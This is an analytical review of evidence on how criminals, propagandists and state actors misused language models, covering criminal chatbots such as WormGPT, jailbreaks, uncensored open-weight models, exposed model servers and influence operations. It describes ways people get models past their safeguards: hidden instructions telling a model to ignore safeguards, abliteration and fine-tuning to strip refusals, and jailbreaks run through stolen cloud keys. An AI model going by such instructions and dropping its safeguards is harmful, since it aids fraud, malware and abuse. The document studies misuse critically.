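Hughes and colleagues studied the subject from the buyers' side, using a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. A keyword search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025, and they read 3,203 of these closely. Far fewer than 97,895 threads were about AI, because the keywords included common words such as "model" and "prompt".

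Of the 3,203 discussions, the researchers picked 600 by random sampling, half of them spread across topics, and used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model running on their own machine, to pick the rest. The model's selection was full of long discussions about coding with AI. The researchers write that this selection alone would have given a wholly misleading picture of what forum users were doing, and that the random samples corrected it. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

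The researchers found plenty of interest in criminal chatbots but very little use. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and posted conversations in which a chatbot had discussed something illegal. Many reviewers said the products were not very useful. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with these chatbots. There were never more than 25 threads about WormGPT at a time. That figure comes from a search for the name, so it avoids the undercount in their topic analysis, where the software left 44% of threads in dedicated AI boards unsorted.

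Discussion of these products declined from early 2024, and by the end of that year sellers had largely stopped advertising new ones on the major forums. Users talked instead about jailbreaking mainstream models. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* had already found that many posts about language models on four forums concerned jailbreaks. But from late 2024 users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within a week or even days. Many reported that DeepSeek's models had lighter safeguards than American ones.

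Some users then turned to open models that they could run offline, where jailbreaks do not expire. They found these models slower and much weaker than closed ones, and running them required expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude from this that safeguards on closed models are a real obstacle for beginners, even though determined people get around them. They call this a surprising conclusion for a paper so critical of the AI industry.

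The conclusion seems right. People who could easily jailbreak a good model would have no reason to use a slow, inferior one. The same evidence shows that open weights gave frustrated users an alternative. How much that matters depends on how far the open models lag behind, which the researchers did not measure. They also cannot say how many crimes the friction prevented, because their evidence is complaints about tools, not records of offences.

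In an exchange from early 2025 that the researchers quote, a user explained how he had used DeepSeek-R1 to disguise known malware from Windows' built-in antivirus program. A second user replied that if this was how people were building the next generation of malware, threat analysts could look forward to a one-hour working day. The researchers found that users who already knew how to program were more satisfied with AI, but mainly for ordinary programming, which needs no jailbreak.

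The researchers extended the study to 10 July 2026, which brought the pool to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads from the new sample. From January 2026, large numbers of forum users began using Anthropic's Claude for general coding. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of AI tools. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were fairly successful.

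The main limitation is that anyone can join these forums, so professional ransomware groups, state hackers and invitation-only circles do not discuss their methods there. Some of the discussion has also moved to Telegram and Discord, and people who have found something that works may keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues answer that criminals usually sell a useful technique sooner or later, so a real breakthrough should have produced a market in tools or guides. That argument is good for criminal chatbots, which exist to be sold, but less convincing for open-weight models in general, because there is little to sell to people who can download a model for free and already know how to use it.

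### The name outlives the product

Sellers kept using WormGPT as a brand. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* reported a steady flow of criminal chatbots on Telegram and judged that many were front ends for jailbroken commercial models. Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* similarly found few true successors, but it called the original the only real language model developed specifically for criminals. That overstates the development involved, because WormGPT was built on a model that volunteers had published two years earlier.

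Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two of the later versions. Both ran as Telegram bots and were advertised on BreachForums, another criminal forum. Each wrote a phishing email and a script for stealing Windows passwords on request. One, on sale from February 2025, revealed that it ran on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The seller sent customers' messages to xAI's servers with hidden instructions to ignore the safeguards.

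The other dated from October 2024 and had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. Simonovich attributes it with high confidence to Mixtral, Mistral's open-weight model. The best evidence is a line in the seller's hidden instructions telling the bot not to answer as the standard Mixtral model would. He also cites technical details of Mixtral's design that the bot gave when pressed, but language models cannot inspect their own design and often describe it incorrectly. He thinks the seller probably also retrained the model on criminal material, but does not show this. It is also unclear whether the seller ran Mixtral himself or rented it from a host that could have cut him off.

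This demonstrated that two harmful products were available, but Simonovich had not reported any victims. *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless states that the use of AI had "directly led to realized harm". Anyone who measures harm by counting entries in such databases will include this one. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* was more careful, adding that US intelligence agencies, OpenAI and Google had so far not considered language models a game changer for state-linked hackers.

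In late 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two more criminal chatbots. One of them, WormGPT 4, went on sale around 27 September 2025 at $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, and its developers would not say what model it used. At the researchers' request, WormGPT 4 wrote a ransom note and a working script to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer, though the researchers called the script rudimentary.

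KawaiiGPT, first seen in July 2025, was free on the code-sharing site GitHub and took less than five minutes to set up. Its creator reported more than 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week, and presented it as a custom-built model. That claim is open to doubt because his weekly update to users listed running costs, which he would hardly have if the model ran on users' computers, and mentioned work involving Grok and Claude. KawaiiGPT may well have been another front end for models on somebody else's servers.

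Unit 42 concludes that its analysis "confirms that attackers are actively using malicious LLMs", but it had only tested two products and noted how many people had subscribed to their channels. In the article, Unit 42 also invites worried readers to contact the company's incident response team, and Simonovich recommends Cato's products at length in his post. Security companies profit when customers are afraid of new threats, and Hughes and colleagues warn that this gives the companies a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. The sellers of criminal chatbots benefit from the same exaggeration, though it can also attract the police.

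The companies' findings still have value despite that incentive. Sancho and Ciancaglini, two Trend Micro researchers, concluded in *Hype vs. Reality* that AI had not disrupted the criminal underground as it had the technology industry. Academics can overstate things too. Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that people with limited skills can now produce complicated cyberattacks, but none of the 22 programs written by their chatbots could break into the call-centre system. In general, the companies are fairly reliable about what a chatbot wrote when they tested it, but much less reliable about what criminals did with it.

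The weakest inference is Unit 42's claim that the existence of KawaiiGPT proves that developers must build safety mechanisms into open-source models. KawaiiGPT's program was openly available on GitHub, but the researchers had not established which model answered the requests or whether its weights were open.

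## Uncensored versions of open models and who uses them, 2023 to 2025

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and, unlike with the first LLaMA, let anyone who accepted the licence download the weights. The licence allowed commercial use, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. An acceptable use policy banned uses including terrorism, fraud, malware and the exploitation of children. Meta could sue people who broke the policy, but only if it could identify them. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 on similar terms. Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023 under the more permissive Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for.

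Uncensored versions of Llama 2 appeared soon after its release. Meta had published both a chat model with safety training and a base model, which only continues text. Anyone who wanted a chatbot without refusals could start from the base model, which had few refusals to remove. Chub AI launched its role-play service on Llama 2 the same month the model was released, and by that autumn the criminal chatbot FreedomGPT was running on an uncensored version.

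People made uncensored models before Llama 2, but in much smaller numbers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 42 new ones on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Of the 5,294 uncensored models whose files specified their design, more than half used Llama's. Three of the paper's four researchers had also worked on the earlier study of criminal chatbots.

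### How people remove refusals

Some developers train a model on conversations from which they have deleted every refusal, so the model has none to imitate. Others train it on harmful answers. A newer method, abliteration, suppresses the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal, without retraining the model. People were using it on Llama 3 by June 2024, less than two months after the model's release. Developers also merge uncensored models with ordinary ones, hoping to keep the strengths of both.

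These methods work fairly well. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a sample of models and counted the replies that contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. Further training raised the share of such replies from 21% to 78%, and abliteration raised it from 13% to 68%. The share was 69% across all the uncensored models they tested, so these models still refused about three requests in ten. Two other language models rated how harmful the replies were, but nobody checked whether the instructions in them would have worked.

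### A census of 11,598 models

Hugging Face held more than 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing each one takes at least ten minutes, so testing them one by one would have taken about 13 years. Lin and colleagues instead used each model's ancestry to infer whether it was uncensored. They collected 17,104 models and linked each one in a graph to the models and datasets its developer said it came from. They labelled 1,218 models uncensored and 1,218 censored, mostly from their descriptions, and trained a classifier to predict the labels of the rest. For example, a model made by retraining an uncensored model on toxic data was very likely to be uncensored too.

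The classifier labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored. That is two-thirds, but the researchers had found about nine-tenths of the 17,104 by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "lewd". The 11,598 models make up less than 2% of all models on Hugging Face.

The paper reports that a random sample of 84 of these models were all uncensored, but its description of the method suggests that only 48 were chosen at random, 12 for each of four ways of making them. The other 36 were apparently models from which those 48 were made. Finding no errors among 48 random models is still compatible with an error rate of about 6%, or some 700 models in the full list. The researchers also do not say what share of requests a model had to answer to count as uncensored, and one that they call uncensored, Konstanta-7B, answered only 58%.

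Even so, the site probably had more than 10,000 uncensored models. Excluding the 8,647 that were compressed copies of other uncensored models leaves about 2,950.

Hugging Face had marked 1,916 of the 11,598 as unsuitable for some audiences. It relies on users to report models that break its rules. Removing a model from the site would often achieve little, because a third of the uncensored models were also available on at least one of five other sites.

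### What 19 million downloads measure

The uncensored model that the paper lists with more than 19 million downloads is Mistral-7B-v0.1, the ordinary base model that Mistral released in September 2023. It is uncensored in the sense that nobody trained it to refuse, but the same is true of most base models, and companies and universities all over the world build on them. Most of the other models in the top ten are ordinary too.

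| Model | Downloads (millions) | Publisher | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 20.0 | Mistral | Base model |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 12.0 | Mistral | General chat model |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.5 | Mistral | General chat model |
| gpt-neo-1.3B | 10.0 | EleutherAI | Base model |
| gpt-neo-2.7B | 8.5 | EleutherAI | Base model |
| zephyr-7b-β | 6.9 | Hugging Face | General chat model |
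| gpt-j-6b | 5.9 | EleutherAI | Base model |
| gpt-neo-125m | 5.7 | EleutherAI | Base model |
| pygmalion-6b | 3.0 | PygmalionAI | Character role-play model |
| starchat-β | 2.6 | Hugging Face | Coding assistant |

The 11,598 models in the census averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The seven models from Mistral and EleutherAI account for 73 million of these, about two in five. More than nine-tenths of the models had fewer than 10,000 downloads each.

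Downloads are also a poor measure of users, let alone of misuse. The count can rise whenever a program fetches a model's files. A company that restarts its servers every night may therefore add hundreds of downloads a year, while someone who downloads a model once and uses it daily for fraud adds one.

The word "uncensored" also covers changes to models that few people outside the Chinese government would call misuse. The second most-liked model in the census, r1-1776, is a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity modified to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

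### What people build with them

Developers' descriptions give a better idea of what the models are for. Lin and colleagues searched them for keywords and found that the largest group, 5,056 models, offered uncensored content in general. Another 3,446 offered sexual or other adult role-play, 2,369 offered adult storytelling, 807 offered unrestricted coding, and 413 offered help with offensive cybersecurity. Many models fell into several categories.

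The researchers then looked for websites that used these models. They found 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text, identified back ends for 65, and confirmed that 52 ran at least one uncensored open model. Of the 52, 37 offered adult role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Two of the seven directories they searched listed only adult chatbots, so the sample is skewed towards sexual content. The most common uncensored back end, used by 18 of the sites, was derived from Llama 2.

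Nearly half of the sites (25 of 52) used a model commercially even though its licence forbade it. These businesses had public web addresses and payment pages, and licence terms still did not stop them, so such terms are unlikely to stop an anonymous fraudster.

The researchers found 229 GitHub projects that used uncensored models and judged only 14 of them malicious. Of those 14, 11 were for role-play and three for storytelling. One was HitlerGPT, a small model trained on Hitler's speeches and writings. Most of the other 215 projects were ordinary tools for running a chatbot or processing documents on one's own computer.

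The researchers found 281 websites and GitHub projects that used an uncensored model, and classified 57 of them (43 websites and 14 projects) as offering malicious services. Most of the 57 offered erotic fiction or role-play, which is lawful for adults in many countries. The paper's abstract refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", which is true only if it counts all 281.

Finally, they searched three criminal forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale and recommended a total of 60 models. These 12 listings are few, but they are the paper's clearest evidence that people on criminal forums wanted open models for crime.

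### Model servers open to anyone

Scans for exposed model servers give outsiders a rare view of self-hosted use. Ollama, a popular free program for running open models, accepts requests only from its own computer by default, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. Over 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for machines exposed this way, and they published the results in January 2026. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. The most common models on them were Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2.

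The scan's 175,108 hosts were never all open at once. About 63,000 of them (36%) appeared only once, and some were probably the same home computer under a new internet address. A core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for three-quarters of all sightings. Other scans found fewer. UpGuard (2025) found about 20,000 exposed Ollama servers, almost triple the figure from two months before, and Censys' *Ollama Drama* reported an earlier count of 10,600. Cisco's security researchers found only about 1,100, of which around 80% were not running a model, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online*.

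According to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management, researchers scanning the hosts could read the system prompt, the standing instructions an owner gives a model, for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. These are shares of models, and many hosts ran several, so host counts based on them are rough. A quarter of the 175,108 hosts is about 43,800, and 7.5% of that is about 3,300, or 1.9% of the total. The same percentages give about 430 hosts in the persistent core. If the hidden prompts were like the visible ones, the full total would be about 13,100 hosts, but nobody knows whether they were. Owners with harmful prompts may also take more care to hide them.

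SentinelOne gives a firmer figure of at least 201 hosts, about one in 900, with standard "uncensored" instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The count is a minimum because the scan would have missed models with their refusals trained out, which need no such instructions. But these instructions do not always work, and a hobbyist may include them just because refusals are annoying.

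These figures do not count crimes or harmful requests, since a system prompt shows only how someone set up a model. A SentinelOne research director told Reuters that some use of this capacity was "obviously criminal", but the company's report does not document a case.

### Hijacked models

Criminals can also use an exposed server without its owner's knowledge. In 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy resembling an unprotected AI service, and that summer an attacker sent it the complete instructions for an automated hacking agent. Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the hijacked model was supposed to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, using about 74 tools to find targets, steal passwords and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The server's owner would pay for the computing, and no provider would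 have an account to ban.

The decoy did not carry out any of the instructions, so Symantec documented an attempted attack but no victims. The agent was designed for commercial models as well as open ones. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent's targets included gateways to companies' paid accounts with commercial providers, and that the attackers had added a jailbreak to get commercial models to cooperate.

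Other companies have seen similar activity. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy servers to drive hacking tools or get past refusals. In June, Sysdig described an attacker who had connected an attack tool to an exposed Ollama server. Most visitors to such servers do much less. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that 11,312 internet addresses contacted 14 decoys over four weeks, but only about 680 (6%) asked a model to generate anything.

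The hijackers wanted free, anonymous computing at least as much as a model without refusals. An ordinary Llama model on a careless owner's server can be useful to them, so counting uncensored models would not show the scale of hijacking. These decoy results all date from 2026, and it is unclear how common hijacking was from 2023 to 2025.

### Sexual role-play

Sexual role-play is the best-documented use of uncensored models, and some of it sexualises minors. One of the clearest cases is Muah.AI, a website that sold "AI girlfriends". Lin and colleagues learned from users' discussions that two of the site's back ends were renamed, uncensored versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3. Its Discord server showed more than 14,000 active users. The researchers found 183 accounts that mentioned paying for a subscription, priced at $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and they treat that count as a minimum.

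In September 2024 a hacker stole the site's database. 404 Media's *Hacked 'AI Girlfriend' Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported many instances of users trying to create chatbots that would role-play child sexual abuse. The data linked the prompts to email addresses, many of which appeared to contain real names. This is unusually direct evidence because it shows what people asked for, not just what a model could do.

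It is less clear how much of the leaked Muah.AI data concerns language models. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024), an entry on a website that tells people whether their data has leaked, describes the stolen prompts as requests for images, though the database may well have held prompts for a language model too. The entry's figure of 1.9 million is the number of exposed email addresses, not the number of people who asked for abusive material. Because Muah.AI's more expensive subscriptions included GPT-4, the breach alone does not show which model answered a given request.

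UpGuard's evidence is much smaller in scale but more firmly connected to open weights. In March 2025, its researchers looked for exposed servers running llama.cpp, the program that had let people run LLaMA on laptops two years earlier. It works only with downloaded models. They found about 400 servers, 117 of which revealed users' prompts. Of these, 50 showed a standard test question and 44 showed nothing. Only three appeared to be in serious use, all for long erotic role-plays.

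UpGuard's researchers recorded the prompts on two of the three servers once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved children, all of them fictional. UpGuard could not tell who ran the servers, but its research director said in WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) that they were probably small set-ups, possibly belonging to individuals.

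Five scenarios out of 108 is about 5%, but two servers are too few to estimate a worldwide rate. UpGuard found these servers because their owners had misconfigured them, and people who know they are producing such material may be more careful. UpGuard did establish that people were using self-hosted open models to generate text that sexualises minors, on servers where no provider was checking.

Whether such text is illegal depends on the country. The legal scholars Fortune consulted in 2024 thought it was probably lawful, but Australian law treats such AI-generated text as child exploitation material in the same way as images, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator.

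### Would closed services have prevented it?

The largest volume of sexual role-play measured in these investigations ran on closed models. In 2024, researchers at the security company Permiso switched on full logging for an Amazon cloud account and deliberately leaked a key to it. Within minutes, somebody was using the key to supply a sexual role-play service. Krebs on Security (2024) reported more than 75,000 successful requests in two days, almost all of them sexual and some involving the abuse of children. The requests used a jailbreak and went to Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's model-rental service. This was about 40 times the daily traffic that UpGuard recorded, although UpGuard checked only once a minute and so must have missed some.

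Closed access let Amazon stop the abuse after it began. The company had noticed the leaked key quickly, but its automatic restrictions did not cover Bedrock. It later restricted the account further, which ended the abuse, and added Bedrock to the services it blocks when a key leaks. Nobody can block a model running on a server in a private home this way. Some of the thieves checked whether an account was logging prompts and left it alone if it was, evidently because they disliked being watched.

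Role-play characters can move between closed and open models because a character is mostly a written description that a user gives to whichever model is available. Graphika's *Character Flaws* identified more than 10,000 chatbots that sexualised minors on five platforms in early 2025, nearly all of them on Chub AI. Some of their creators recommended ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others recommended open models such as Mixtral. Graphika's researchers did not talk to these chatbots, so the figure counts only their descriptions. Of the 52 websites in Lin and colleagues' study, 71% also offered closed models or open ones with their safeguards intact.

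Sexual role-play with language models, including some about minors, would still have existed if every model had been closed. There would probably have been less of it, because suppliers could have lost access to the models more easily. Permiso's two-day experiment cost $3,500, mostly for role-play requests, and a business that cannot pay such bills has to keep stealing keys to other people's accounts. One that does pay can still lose its own account, as builders of erotic bots on OpenAI's models had found. With open weights, a site can choose a model that does not refuse, run it on rented machines and operate for years without breaking into anyone's account. No one knows how much less role-play there would have been without open models, because no one has counted the users who switched after a ban.

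Companies that host open models for customers could prevent some of this by filtering prompts and replies. The Australian regulator questioned four companion services about their practices from July to September 2025. It found that two of them, Chub AI and Nomi, had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation and did not check inputs and outputs across all their models. Chub AI withdrew from Australia in response to the regulator's demands. Australians who had already downloaded a model and a set of characters could keep using them at home.

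## Propaganda, surveillance and military use of Llama models, 2024 to 2025

Political operators and governments were also using open-weight models by 2024. Outsiders know this mostly because the people involved revealed it themselves. A bot network posted parts of its own instructions, Chinese military researchers published a paper, a programmer pasted code into ChatGPT, and a propagandist showed his code in a French television interview.

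### A bot network that changed models

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that posted text from a language model. Linvill and Warren, both at Clemson University, counted more than 130,000 posts since January 2024, all replies to real users. Some praised Donald Trump or attacked Democratic senators, and many were about sport, probably to make the accounts look ordinary. The political posts gave opinions and rarely stated outright falsehoods. Linvill and Warren could not identify the operator. They thought the network took too much work for a lone hobbyist, and that its targets, which included two Republican primaries, did not suggest a foreign state. That left a domestic campaign as a likely explanation.

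The accounts accidentally revealed which models they used. On 7 May one of them replied to Senator Sherrod Brown with a greeting from "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". From June, many posts included the name Dolphin, a family of uncensored models that the developer Eric Hartford makes by retraining open-weight ones. Linvill and Warren traced a few posts that mentioned kittens and a $2,000 tip to a system prompt on Hartford's blog, which promises the model a tip for obeying and warns that a kitten will die each time it refuses. The prompt did not always stop the model from objecting. One account posted an apology that writing the tweet went against its programming, followed by a note that the reply would save kittens.

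If Linvill and Warren are right, the same operator used a closed model and then an open one for the same job. Evidence of such a switch is rare because a closed provider cannot see what customers use after they leave, and someone who finds a self-hosted model usually cannot tell what its owner used before.

The evidence that the network used a closed OpenAI model is thin, because it consists of one published post that may have come from an open model. Open models trained on OpenAI's output, as Stanford's Alpaca was, sometimes introduce themselves as OpenAI's. The evidence for Dolphin is better but does not show which version the operator used. Hartford has built Dolphin models on Llama 3, but the two versions that Linvill and Warren link to are built on Mistral's models, so the network may never have used Llama.

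Nobody has established why the operator switched either. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) notes that Dolphin has fewer constraints than ChatGPT. But the network had already written more than 1,200 posts about Ohio's Republican Senate primary in March and attacked senators over a health treaty in May. If it was using OpenAI's models then, their safeguards did not stop it. Output rose sharply from mid-June, about when Dolphin appeared, but the debate between Biden and Trump was also approaching.

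By mid-September the bot network on X had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost or like for every 23 posts. Its accounts had an average of 24 followers, and most of those followers were apparently fake. A typical post got several dozen views, which suggests a few million views in total. Both candidates the network supported in Republican primaries lost, the second after more than 2,800 posts. X removed many of the accounts after NBC News asked about them, according to News Minimalist's *AI bot network promotes Republican candidates and policies on X, study finds*.

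### ChatBIT

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military chatbot on one of Meta's models. The story, Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), drew on a paper the researchers had published in June. That paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), describes fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 military dialogue records collected online. The researchers called the result ChatBIT and meant it to answer questions for analysts who work from public sources. Two of the institutes involved belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

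Reuters called the base model Llama 2, but the release date it gave, February 2023, and the name in the paper both fit the first LLaMA. If the researchers used the first LLaMA, they needed either Meta's approval or a leaked copy, though by 2024 they could have used Llama 2 instead.

Reuters also wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) traces the figure to Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also built on LLaMA that had allegedly reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance in a separate evaluation. The ChatBIT paper compared the two models, and ChatBIT beat Vicuna by between 1.6 and 3.2 points on four 100-point measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. These gains are small, and the measures do not check whether an answer is true.

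Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, dismissed the 100,000 records used to fine-tune ChatBIT as "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because ChatBIT's makers were only fine-tuning a model that Meta had already trained, and Alpaca was fine-tuned on about half as many examples.

Pineau had good reason to doubt that the researchers had achieved much, because Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do and the paper did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Cheung also describes researchers at a state aircraft company who used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming, and whose scores in a simulation rose by 25 to 31%. These papers and simulations show that researchers are trying to improve China's defence capabilities by adapting Llama, but they do not establish Cheung's conclusion that they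 are succeeding.

The PLA also had many alternatives to Llama. Haver (2025) judged in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. In October 2024, a research institute of a state arms company applied for a patent on a military intelligence model built on ChatGLM, an open Chinese model. The PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. Haver could not tell how effective these tools were, and warned that their developers have reason to exaggerate. Llama may have saved Chinese researchers some time in 2023 and 2024, but its marginal contribution was probably small and shrinking.

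Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which banned military use. Three days after the story appeared, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. The timing makes this look like a response to the story, but partnerships with more than a dozen companies take longer than three days to arrange. Clegg (2024) argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that China and other competitors were racing to build open models, and that the United States would be safer if American ones became the world standard. One partner, Scale AI, was already adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities.

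Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama's licence still prohibited military use. Until Meta made its exception, the ban could deter an American contractor that feared a lawsuit, but it had not stopped PLA researchers from using Llama for military purposes and publishing the work in a journal.

### A surveillance tool that needed debugging

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* reported that the company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote in Chinese, kept mainland business hours and had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other sites, pick out discussions such as calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and pass the findings to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT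 proofread claims that findings had already reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify these descriptions.

Another account in the group asked ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the tool. The model named most often in the code was llama3.1:8b, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, run through Ollama. The design was realistic, since a model of that size can sort posts by subject. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool used OpenAI's models and could not tell whether anyone had deployed the code. There is good evidence that somebody was developing the tool, but no evidence that it identified a protester.

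The developers used a closed model for programming and paperwork, and apparently chose an open one for the surveillance itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) later observed that people running such operations may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI's ban ended the programming help but could not stop the developers from running Llama. OpenAI would not have learned of the tool if the programmer had also used an open model to debug it.

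OpenAI suggested that the operators of open-source models could help assess the surveillance tool's impact, but if the model was self-hosted, its operator was whoever was running the surveillance.

### CopyCop

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news websites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The security company found at least 200 new sites in 2025, mostly posing as local news outlets in France and the United States, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany's election. Their main purpose was to weaken Western support for Ukraine. According to The Washington Post and the US Treasury, the GRU paid for Dougan's language model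 servers.

The evidence that CopyCop used self-hosted Llama models is fairly strong. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and complained that Western models were biased against Russian news. The code visible in his television interview restarted Ollama, and a server linked to him had a login page for a program for chatting with self-hosted models.

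Recorded Future is less certain about the version. It names two candidates, Dolphin 2.9 and Lexi Uncensored, both based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It chose them because they were the most popular uncensored models that roughly matched the January 2023 knowledge cutoff given in model output in one of CopyCop's articles. Models often give the wrong cutoff, and popularity is weak evidence of which model a single operator in Moscow installed.

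The date was visible because a message from the model to its operator appeared in the middle of a news article. Other articles ended with assurances about their objective tone or statements that the source text was unclear. Recorded Future suggests that removing the models' refusals made them worse at following instructions. Small models make such mistakes anyway, so the uncensoring may not be the cause, but a larger closed model would probably have made fewer.

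CopyCop's stories reached people, but the articles written by Llama seem to have contributed little. The model mostly rewrote real news to make the sites look like working newspapers. The stories that spread were fabrications, such as forged documents and deepfake videos of supposed whistleblowers, which pro-Russian influencers promoted on social media. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried such original material or been mentioned on social media, and the other 29 were republishing rewritten news. A year earlier, Recorded Future had found that CopyCop's new AI-generated articles got little or no amplification, and judged that people had probably written the targeted articles.

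Recorded Future rates the network's stories at three or four, and occasionally five, on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far propaganda spreads. A three means a story has spread through several communities on several platforms, a four means mainstream media have picked it up, and a five means celebrities or other prominent people have repeated it. The ratings don't measure whether a story changed anyone's mind. They also apply to the whole operation, so they cannot be credited to Llama.

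### How many people AI-written propaganda reached

Other bot networks had similar figures to the one Clemson studied. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that a later network on X posted 123,000 replies that got 4.7 million views, or about 38 each. The Insider did not name the model used. According to Futurism, Linvill told NBC News in 2025 that another set of pro-Trump bots, which also got few views, were "not really there to get engagement". By that account, they only had to be seen now and then by people reading the replies. If so, likes and reposts are a poor measure of the bots' effect, because a reader who scrolls past five replies praising a candidate may come to think the candidate is popular without liking or reposting any of them.

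No one has measured whether this propaganda works. Linvill told Axios that AI posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters in 2024. But he also told NBC News that bad actors were only beginning to learn the technique, a comment reproduced in Reader Supported News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*.

Meta published the broadest assessment. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024) reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Meta had taken down around 20 new covert influence operations and found that such networks gained only a little productivity from generative AI. It looks for coordinated behaviour, such as fake accounts acting together, so it can remove a network whether people or AI wrote the posts.

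The 1% figure is weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because fact-checkers rate false claims and the Clemson network mostly posted opinions. Fact-checkers can also recognise a fake photograph more easily than machine-written text. Clegg acknowledged that several operations had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards, and the Clemson network was on X. Meta also had an interest in the result, as the owner of the platforms and the publisher of Llama. Its finding about productivity is more useful because its investigators looked at whole operations, not just at posts that fact-checkers had reviewed.

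CopyCop's articles may also have influenced AI models, which Dougan has openly said he wants to do. Recorded Future warns that when hundreds of sites repeat a story, a chatbot that searches the web can treat it as well confirmed. An article that no person reads could therefore still affect a chatbot's answers, and engagement figures would not capture this. Recorded Future did not measure how often it happened.

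### Control or cost

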